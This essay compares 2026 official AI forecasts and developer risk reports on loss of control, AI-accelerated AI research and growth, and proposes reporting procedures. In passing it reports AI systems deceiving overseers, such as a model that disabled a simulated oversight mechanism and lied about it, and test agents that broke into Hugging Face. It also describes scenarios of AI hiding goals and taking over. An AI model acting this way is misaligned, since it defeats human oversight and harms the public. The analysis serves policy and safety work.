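Four recent documents are entirely about AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for the governments that had met at Bletchley Park, assesses the most capable systems and their risks. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five. A new United Nations scientific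 panel then released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment and the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, both from early 2026, cover much more than AI.

| Document | Horizon | Treatment of the three possibilities | Probabilities for them | Disagreement | Who answers for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
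| Bengio and colleagues (international) | Mostly 2030 | Faster AI research and loss of control in the summary, no growth forecast there | Two estimates of a sudden speed-up, in the body | Described, without names | The writers and their chair |
| United Nations panel | Short, medium and long term, undated | Loss of control in the summary, faster AI research and extreme growth in the body | None | Described for economics, barely for control | 40 members, by broad consensus |
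| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | 2030 | AI that surpasses people in the summary, AI's role in AI research in the body | None, by choice | Described, with citations | Six named authors |
| Government Office for Science (UK) | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Loss of control and "substantial" growth in the summary, automated AI research in the body | None, by choice | Different futures, no dissents | The office |
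| US threat assessment | Mostly the next year | AI mainly as a magnifier of existing threats | None | One joint view | The director of national intelligence |
| CBO baseline | 2036 | One central path for growth | None | One agency view | CBO |

Three of the four summaries devoted to AI mention loss of control, so official bodies are willing to raise the subject. But none of the six summaries gives a probability for any of the three possibilities. A minister who reads only the summaries can't tell whether any of them is likely enough to justify preparing for it.

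### The international report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the international report, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers use these comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, while Bengio has ultimate responsibility. A government can object to a sentence but cannot block it, whereas at the IPCC it could hold out until the other delegates gave way. In return, no government has to endorse the text. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any government.

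Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope in 2026, which made more room for unusual dangers. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, and left the broader concerns to others such as the UN panel. In Britain's pandemic plan, by contrast, a narrow scope excluded unusual possibilities.

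The executive summary states that progress by 2030 could stall, continue or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. It also has a paragraph on loss of control, which reassures readers that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it. The chapter on loss of control states at the start that some experts consider human extinction a possible result, but the summary does not mention this.

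The summary also leaves out the estimates of a sudden speed-up. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. The superforecasters raised their figure to 18 percent for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month. A government that would gain by preparing at any probability above 2 percent would gain whichever group is right. The writers had reasons to leave these figures out of a short summary, since they come from a pilot study and a tripling of the pace is much less than the runaway process some people fear. Even so, most busy readers will miss the numbers in the document that are most useful for deciding whether to prepare.

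The chapter on loss of control gives no probability but breaks the danger into three conditions. AI systems would have to be able to undermine human control, they would have to tend to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement among experts to different expectations about these conditions. A reader who disagrees with the writers' overall judgment can still use the conditions to decide what to watch. The laboratory evidence is mixed. One model, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about this. But models also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to copy themselves onto.

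Parts of the report were soon out of date. It draws on evidence published before December 2025 and lists tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including multi-day projects without help and mathematics that requires novel insight. By July 2026, AI agents were settling open mathematical questions.

The projection for software was also too slow. At the end of 2025 the best systems could complete half-hour programming tasks 80 percent of the time, and the length of such tasks had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach

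0.5 × 2^(48/7) ≈ 58 hours

after four years, or about seven working days. The United Nations panel reproduces a newer estimate, based on tasks that systems complete half the time, of a doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024. If the same rate applies, the figure after four years is

0.5 × 2^(48/4.6) ≈ 690 hours,

or about four months of work. Bengio and colleagues expected tasks of several hours by 2027, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours at the 80 percent level by May 2026. The writers had warned that progress might accelerate, so their range survived better than their central projection. An annual report can hardly avoid this problem, but dating each projection and stating the doubling time behind it would let readers update it themselves.

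### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July and announced that the panel is preparing its first comprehensive report for 2027.

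The resolution that created the panel imposed the report's largest exclusion by limiting the panel's work to the "non-military domain". The report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military use of AI in chemical and biological weapons. The panel states this limit and quotes the resolution, which is better than letting readers assume that it found nothing to worry about. But even in later reports, the panel will find it hard to assess a danger that begins with an arms race between governments.

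Within that limit, the members decided what to include. The report represents their "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point. On loss of control, the text is no milder than the international report, though a consensus rule might be expected to soften it. The United Nations summary warns that rapidly improving capabilities, combined with weak risk management, "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It leaves out the international report's points that current systems are too weak to escape control and that some experts find the whole idea implausible.

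The panel mentions in its summary that people use AI to develop AI, but discusses the possible feedback loop only in the body. There it writes that AI developers reportedly generate 75 percent of their new code with AI, and that some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. The percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers must also choose what to try and may wait a long time for the results of large experiments. The panel gives better evidence from tests on research engineering, where AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. It adds that systems have improved since those tests.

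Another section describes "self-improving agents" and "exponential acceleration of the technology" as part of AI's long-term path. The panel does not date its short, medium and long terms or give a probability of reaching any of them. A finance ministry planning for 2030 and one planning for 2060 could therefore both conclude that the passage does not apply to them.

The panel's treatment of growth has a similar weakness. It says economic forecasts "span an order of magnitude", but its own examples differ by much more. At the low end, AI adds less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. At the high end, nearly complete automation multiplies output by ten, while wages fall sharply and workers' share of national income drops from around 60 percent toward zero. The panel doesn't say how long the tenfold rise would take. Over ten years, it would require growth of about 26 percent a year,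 far beyond modern experience, but over 50 years it would require less than 5 percent.

The panel then uses the Chicago Fed survey as a middle estimate. The text describes 1.2 percent a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote gives the same figure as total productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI. A reader who misses the footnote could greatly overestimate how much economists expect from AI.

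### Scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. In the first, AI systems remain about as capable as they were in 2025. In the last, they match or surpass people at thinking tasks, pursue broad goals on their own and change their plans when circumstances change. The group consulted experts, studied trends and concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". Their working paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, so they could publish a wide range of scenarios without negotiating it among governments.

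The most extreme case was still less visible in shorter accounts of the OECD paper's scenarios. The paper includes a variant of the fastest scenario called "Superintelligence". Its summary does not name this variant, although it allows for variations and for AI that broadly surpasses human abilities. Bengio and colleagues reproduced only the four main scenarios in the international report, where the fastest one compares AI to "human-level remote workers". Limited space is enough to explain the omission, and the international report refers readers to the full paper. But someone who reads only the shorter version might think that AI comparable to a capable remote worker was the most extreme outcome the OECD group considered.

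The paper also sets out the evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26 percent faster. In a trial with experienced developers, AI slowed them by about 20 percent, although they believed it had helped. Both results come from tools available by 2025, and the two groups did different work. The results give reason to doubt developers' own impressions of how much AI helps them, but they don't rule out faster research with better systems.

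The Government Office for Science went further in June 2026 with its fifth scenario, "Take-Off", in which AI systems outperform experts at virtually all thinking tasks from 2029. The United States and China race each other and neglect safety. The AI systems conceal goals they acquired during training and now control critical systems well enough to cause severe harm. The summary includes this scenario and lists as a key finding that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervene. The office says the document is not a statement of policy, but the foreword is by the government's chief scientific adviser, which shows that a report can have official approval and still include a frightening possibility.

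The way the office chose its scenarios helps explain why it kept an extreme one. For the first set, developed in 2023, it identified five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Its staff removed those that contradicted themselves, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. A vote on which future was most likely, or a median of everyone's expectations, would probably have left the extremes out. In 2026 the office added a sixth uncertainty and a scenario of widespread prosperity, the latter to balance the risks and opportunities.

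But none of the five British scenarios has progress stopping at the current level, a possibility the OECD group included. Even in the slowest, AI systems in 2030 write nearly all code and are substantially more capable than those of 2026. To support this choice, the office notes that the length of programming tasks AI could complete half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That makes a stall look less likely than it did when the OECD group finished its analysis in October 2025, but it doesn't rule one out. A department that had budgeted for savings from better AI would want to know what happens if it doesn't get them.

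Neither group gives probabilities. The OECD paper cites the uncertainty of AI's path, and its experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The Government Office for Science goes further and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Yet it also writes that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that systems in 2030 will "likely" work with more autonomy. If the evidence supports those judgments, it could also support a rough comparison of how likely "Take-Off" is relative to "Slow Burn", the mildest scenario. Without one, readers have to guess how likely the scenarios are, much as they did with RCP8.5.

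The four official documents that mention loss of control or superhuman AI are also closer to one or two independent opinions than to four, because they share advisers, staff and sources. Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and advised the OECD group. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the international report's secretariat and helped write the British scenarios. The UN panel and the British office both cite the international report. Some sharing of advisers makes sense in a small field.

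### The threat assessment and the budget baseline

The Annual Threat Assessment covers a much shorter period, mainly the next year. In it, the intelligence agencies treat AI mainly as something that worsens existing threats, for example by helping hostile states and criminals. This approach assumes that a person or a government is using the AI. It fits cyberattacks well but leaves little room for a system that nobody controls, because the agencies would have no adversary behind it to study.

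CBO is cautious for a different reason. Congress needs a single economic baseline for measuring the cost of new bills. If that baseline assumed an AI boom, legislators could plan to spend tax revenue that might never arrive. A baseline with growth close to past rates is therefore reasonable. But CBO's four alternative scenarios all assume a worse economy, so none of them shows what would happen if growth were far above trend.

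A fairly modest boom would change CBO's best-known number. Suppose that growth is 1.3 percentage points a year higher than in the baseline for ten years. That is roughly the gap between most official baselines and what economists in the Chicago Fed survey expect from rapid AI progress. The economy in 2036 would then be

1.013^10 ≈ 1.14

times as large as in the baseline. If the government owed the same number of dollars, federal debt would be about 105 percent of GDP instead of the projected 120 percent. Higher tax revenue would lower the figure further, while higher interest rates or payments to displaced workers could raise it. CBO does not need to predict any of this to publish it as a fifth alternative. The result would show Congress how much of the debt projection depends on an assumption about technology.

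### Two views of official restraint

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (September 2026), Ken Klippenstein, an American journalist who covers the intelligence agencies, argues that they are right to treat AI as magnifying existing threats. The international report offers some support for this view. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, but judged that current systems could not yet escape human control. An assessment of the coming year should give more space to a danger with documented cases than to one that depends on future capabilities. The agencies also have sources inside foreign governments and criminal networks, but no obvious advantage over computer scientists in predicting how AI systems will behave.

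Others point out that many experts have since shortened their forecasts. In the large expert survey that RAND's researchers cite, the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task without help moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047. Experts may have learned something important in that time, but such a large shift also means that their earlier dates were unreliable, and the new ones may be too. Specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in clean energy, so optimism about technology does not always reflect better information.

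The better argument against the agencies' restraint comes from their own rule, which lets them include a more distant danger if early attention would help. Bengio and colleagues think that managing loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation". For instance, reliable tests take years to develop, and governments would need them before deciding which AI systems power grids and banks may use. Klippenstein's view is a good reason to keep loss of control out of the assessment's main judgments, but a weaker reason to leave it out altogether. The agencies could add a short passage giving an approximate date, how uncertain it is, and a few signs that would make them more concerned.

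### *AI 2027*, a scenario that nobody had to approve

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. It describes the next few years almost month by month. A fictional American company automates programming in early 2027, uses its AI to speed up research, and has superintelligent systems by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company races against China and the AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which the company slows down and people keep control.

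"AI 2027" has a lot in common with the British government's "Take-Off" scenario, including the race with China and the AI systems with hidden goals. The main difference is that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published dates, probability distributions and the code behind them. They published under their own names and didn't need a ministry's permission. They also said that 2027 was closer to their single most likely year than to their median, though many readers took the title as a prediction.

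The detailed criticism arrived within three months. A physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the calculations in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), and objected above all to one way of extending the trend in task length. Under an ordinary exponential trend, each doubling takes the same time. Kokotajlo's group gave considerable weight to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, then all of them together take

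5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

On this curve, AI can complete tasks of any length after 50 months. Titotal pointed out that this date hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. A system that can manage one-minute tasks and one that can manage one-hour tasks both become able to complete tasks of any length in the same month, as long as their next doubling takes equally long. The date therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, and titotal found little evidence or theory to support that choice.

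The two curves can look alike over a few years of data and then diverge widely. An AI that can do one-hour tasks needs about 14.3 doublings to reach tasks that would take a person ten years. That takes 71 months if each doubling takes 5 months, but only 39 months if each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last. Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections, and in December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates.

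Since then the trend has moved partly in the group's direction. The two measurements that the Government Office for Science cites, 4 minutes and 12 hours, are 7.5 doublings apart over 23 months, or about one doubling every three months. Either measurement could be unusual, however, and the line fitted to all the measurements since October 2024 gives a doubling time of 4.6 months. Both figures are shorter than the 6.6 months of earlier years. But one speed-up is not evidence that every doubling will be shorter than the last, so titotal's objection to the curve still holds.

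*AI 2027* is in some respects a poor model for an official forecast, because a single vivid story doesn't show readers how many other futures were possible. But an outsider could criticize its numbers in detail, and the forecasters could then correct them. "Take-Off" has no probability attached, so even if 2030 looks nothing like it, nobody will be able to tell whether the British scientists overestimated the danger.

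## What AI developers' own risk reports include and leave out

AI developers have information that government forecasters lack. They can test a model months before anyone outside can use it, and they can see how much it helps their own researchers. They publish some of what they learn, mainly in system cards and risk reports.

### System cards, risk reports and thresholds

A system card, published with a new AI model, describes how the developer tested the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report covers all of a developer's models over a period and gives the developer's argument about how dangerous they are. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of a system card from the AI company Anthropic, when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, the company has to explain what that changes in its latest risk report.

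A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to act, for instance by adding safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the lower one, CB-1, concerns existing weapons and the higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. The card also mentions a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", meaning that AI greatly speeds up AI development.

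According to *The Claude Fable*, an online digest of Anthropic's publications, specialists at the company write up their findings for these documents and colleagues comment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, then makes the final determination.

Anthropic's second risk report came out in August 2026 and covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page report, lists the changes. Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, neither of them above "low". It raised one after finding that an automated filter for chemical and biological requests had had a gap for eleven months. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

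Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its chapter on misalignment. This warning takes up less than a page, sharing page 68 with two others. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is the AI model being assessed, so its review provides little independent scrutiny.

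### Mythos 5.2 and biology

In November 2026 Anthropic released a model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. The company judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts worked with the model on demanding scientific scenarios, and graders scored their reports. No report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that a team without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the new submissions, compared with 8.4 days for those made with Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have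 finished within 16 hours without the model. But the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how novel a minor variation was.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, and calls the results a modest improvement. He expects somebody to eventually find a way around these failures and cause a step change, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the rise from 8.4 to 15 days brought the model halfway to CB-2 or barely closer.

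A simple example shows how a correct "no" can come just before a jump. Suppose that a project has ten steps, and that a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the project with a probability of

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%.

A model with an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each step of a ten-step project has about an 11 percent chance of completing it. At 90 percent per step, the chance is about 35 percent. If the threshold is a 25 percent chance of completing the project, a developer testing the model at 80 percent will correctly report that it has not crossed the threshold. The next model would cross it easily with only the usual improvement from one model to the next.

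In real projects, a failed step does less damage because people can notice and repair it, which makes progress smoother. But if most failures have a common cause, such as poor judgment about novelty, fixing it could improve many steps at once.

Testing can still detect a large increase in capabilities after it happens. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally after such an increase. A threshold test is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to release a finished model, but a poor way to predict what the next one will be able to do. A laboratory or health ministry may need more time to prepare than the interval between two models.

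Anthropic has recognised part of this problem. Since February 2026 it has focused less on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on overall risk. But it still mostly assesses the risk from models it already has.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In May 2026, the evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's first risk report, which had come out in February (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

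In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

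This exclusion is well documented because an outsider saw both versions. The public sentence was accurate as a best estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to think the true number was lower. But the public version omitted the company's view that it might already have passed 2. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why. The company may have been protecting confidential data, or the drafters may have wanted a simpler statement.

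In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The review came out almost four months after that date.

The fuller study METR published with it, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal data. Most of METR's team took the data to mean that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Team members would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main published evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how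 METR analysed the benchmarks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the increase to AI. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

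times the old rate. If the pace has tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times, and if the pace is 1.3 times the old rate, to only 1.24. So even somebody who had read the internal data could not be sure whether AI's own contribution was above or below 2.

The evidence mainly concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. AP (2026) left out this limit when it summarised the study as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

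People who read the same evidence also disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thought it already had. Days later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. After the August report, he had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expected companies to act cautiously when a model was obviously risky but had not technically crossed a threshold.

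Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons between its February and August reports. The change may be an improvement, since METR had found the February argument too narrow. But readers can no longer tell how far the models have advanced by comparing the two reports' ratings alone.

### What outsiders may see and publish

The terms of a review limit how independent an outside reviewer's findings can be. METR did review work for Anthropic's readers under three different arrangements in the autumn of 2026.

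| METR's work | What METR could examine | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's misalignment chapter | The internal report only | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Test of Mythos 5.2 before release | The model, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit METR's draft, subject to METR's approval |
| Study of accelerating research | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Redact non-public information |

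Anthropic did not use its right of veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes to wording and method after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. A right of veto may still influence a reviewer who wants to be invited back, and readers cannot see that influence in the text.

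Anthropic redacted the study of research much more heavily. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

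METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be more alarming than the rest. Mowshowitz, however, reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. Access clearly changed some minds, since he notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

Risk reports can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR's (2026) summary in the Mythos 5.2 system card appeared on 9 November but describes what METR had observed by 23 September. METR had thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. By the time the summary appeared, METR had learned enough from its larger study to refer readers to that study instead.

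Outsiders can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR then published an investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Investigators in such cases start from what the agents did, so they can go beyond a developer's list of thresholds and describe behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. But they arrive after the event and generally need the company's records to reconstruct it.

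### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave two apparently different accounts of its progress within two months. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

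On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. Many readers would take the term to mean AI building its successors without people, which is a much stronger claim.

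The October finding concerns a rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about a cause of progress. AI can contribute a great deal to progress that is not speeding up. Suppose that easy improvements are running out, and that a laboratory's pace would have fallen by 30 percent without AI. If AI multiplies the remaining pace by 1.43, the result is

0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1.0,

so the capability index keeps rising at its old rate. Somebody who looks only at the index will conclude that AI has made no difference, although progress would be nearly a third slower without it.

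The two accounts also cover different periods. Google released more Gemini 4 models after its October report, and AI may have helped more with those. A faster release schedule does not necessarily mean faster growth in ability, because a company can divide the same improvement among more models.

The accounts come closest to contradicting each other over Argon. In October the company explained Argon's high score without crediting help from AI. If Kavukcuoglu meant to include Argon among the recent gains, one of the explanations is incomplete. Otherwise both can be true, and the October report is better evidence on whether progress had accelerated by then, because it rests on a measurement. The report does not rule out a later acceleration. METR's finding at Anthropic does not contradict it either, since two companies can use AI differently and start from different trends.

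Either account alone could mislead a government. An official who read only the October report might decide there was no feedback loop to prepare for, and one who read only the interview might think the loop was already running without people.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Risk reports depend on employees who are willing to raise unwelcome possibilities. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

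OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

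These accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can have legitimate reasons to control how sensitive information is shared, even with a trusted evaluator. It could also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose views it dislikes. The public statements do not show which, if either, happened here.

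The fear of a chilling effect has some basis whoever is right, because colleagues who don't know the details have to guess which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones may stop having borderline conversations with outsiders. Economists whom nobody had openly threatened told the IMF's evaluators about similar self-censorship. But the letter only records a fear, and its signatories were in a dispute with their former employer. A confidential survey of the remaining staff, or a fall in the number of written objections to safety decisions, would be better evidence that people had stopped speaking up.

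### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to exaggerate

Lawsuits give a company another reason to be careful about what it writes. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A plaintiff can cite a company's published warning about a danger as evidence that the company foresaw the harm. Keeping the warning private offers only limited protection, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, and a jury may think worse of a company that knew about a danger and did not mention it.

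Developers also leave out information to protect commercial secrets, as Anthropic's redactions show. The evidence that would best convince outsiders that AI is speeding up research might also help competitors speed up their own.

A company that wants customers, recruits and investors has reason to present its models as extraordinary. On its launch page for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The system card describes the same model misjudging how novel its biological ideas were. Both descriptions can be correct, since a computer can check a formal proof but not the value of a research idea. But a customer who reads the launch page and a regulator who reads the system card will form different impressions of the model.

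In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, citing AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. Such a warning also signals to investors how powerful the company's products are, so some critics dismiss companies' warnings as advertising. But in its August report, Anthropic had published only the less dramatic half of its estimate, which a company seeking attention would have had no reason to do. The desire for publicity seems to affect launches and interviews more than risk reports.

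### What securities law adds

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion in the base offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A company that first sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus that describes the main risks to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company leaves out an important fact needed to avoid misleading them. No comparable rule lets the public sue because a voluntary risk report left out a remote possibility.

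In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event to investors depends on both its probability and its size. This is close to a reader's rule of comparing p × L with the cost of preparing, so a company's lawyers cannot safely leave out an event just because it will probably not happen.

But when the penalty for omitting a risk is heavy and there is almost none for a needless warning, a company has reason to list nearly everything. If the penalty for omitting a risk that materialises is 100 times the penalty for including one that doesn't, a company has reason to include any risk with a probability above 1/101, or about 1 percent, even if it gets no credit for being right. The result can resemble the worst-case list that Sherman Kent rejected in 1964. The rules do not require companies to give a probability for each risk, so an investor may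 find a lawsuit, a shortage of chips and the loss of control over AI described in similar language a few pages apart.

A warning in a prospectus, or the lack of one in a risk report, is therefore only weak evidence of how likely a company considers a danger. The two documents also cover different losses. A prospectus covers losses to investors, who can lose no more than they paid for their shares, whereas a risk report has to cover harm to people who own no shares and could lose far more. Anthropic's risk reports are also more useful for checking the company's reasoning, because they break a danger into separate claims and rate how likely each one is. In August, for example, Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere, and only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would limit the harm if they did.

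## How to keep transformative possibilities in an AI report

Suppose a government office is writing a report on AI in December 2026, and some of its experts think AI could be doing most AI research within three years. After a few rounds of comments, the published text might read: "AI may play a growing role in AI research, and some experts believe that faster progress cannot be excluded." This invented sentence is as vague as the intelligence agencies' 1985 warning about tensions in the Soviet Union. No reviewer would object to it, but it wouldn't help readers decide whether to prepare.

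The office could keep transformative possibilities in its report by taking seven steps: set its rule for inclusion before drafting, collect judgments privately, report their spread, include the tail in the summary, attach conditions and triggers, print dissents under their authors' names, and record what it left out. Nobody has tested the whole procedure. A few steps have experimental support, and the rest rely on cases such as the IPCC's sea-level table.

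### Tests of the usual remedies

More often, institutions that worry about missing something appoint a devil's advocate, hold a premortem or give analysts a structured worksheet. These exercises mainly help a group think of possibilities, but in the cases in this report, from Cuba to the IMF, somebody had usually thought of the possibility already.

A devil's advocate argues against the group on instruction. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this with real disagreement. Each participant read arguments about how much compensation to award. The arguments seemed to come from three other people, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the sum should be low, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. Some participants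 believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases.

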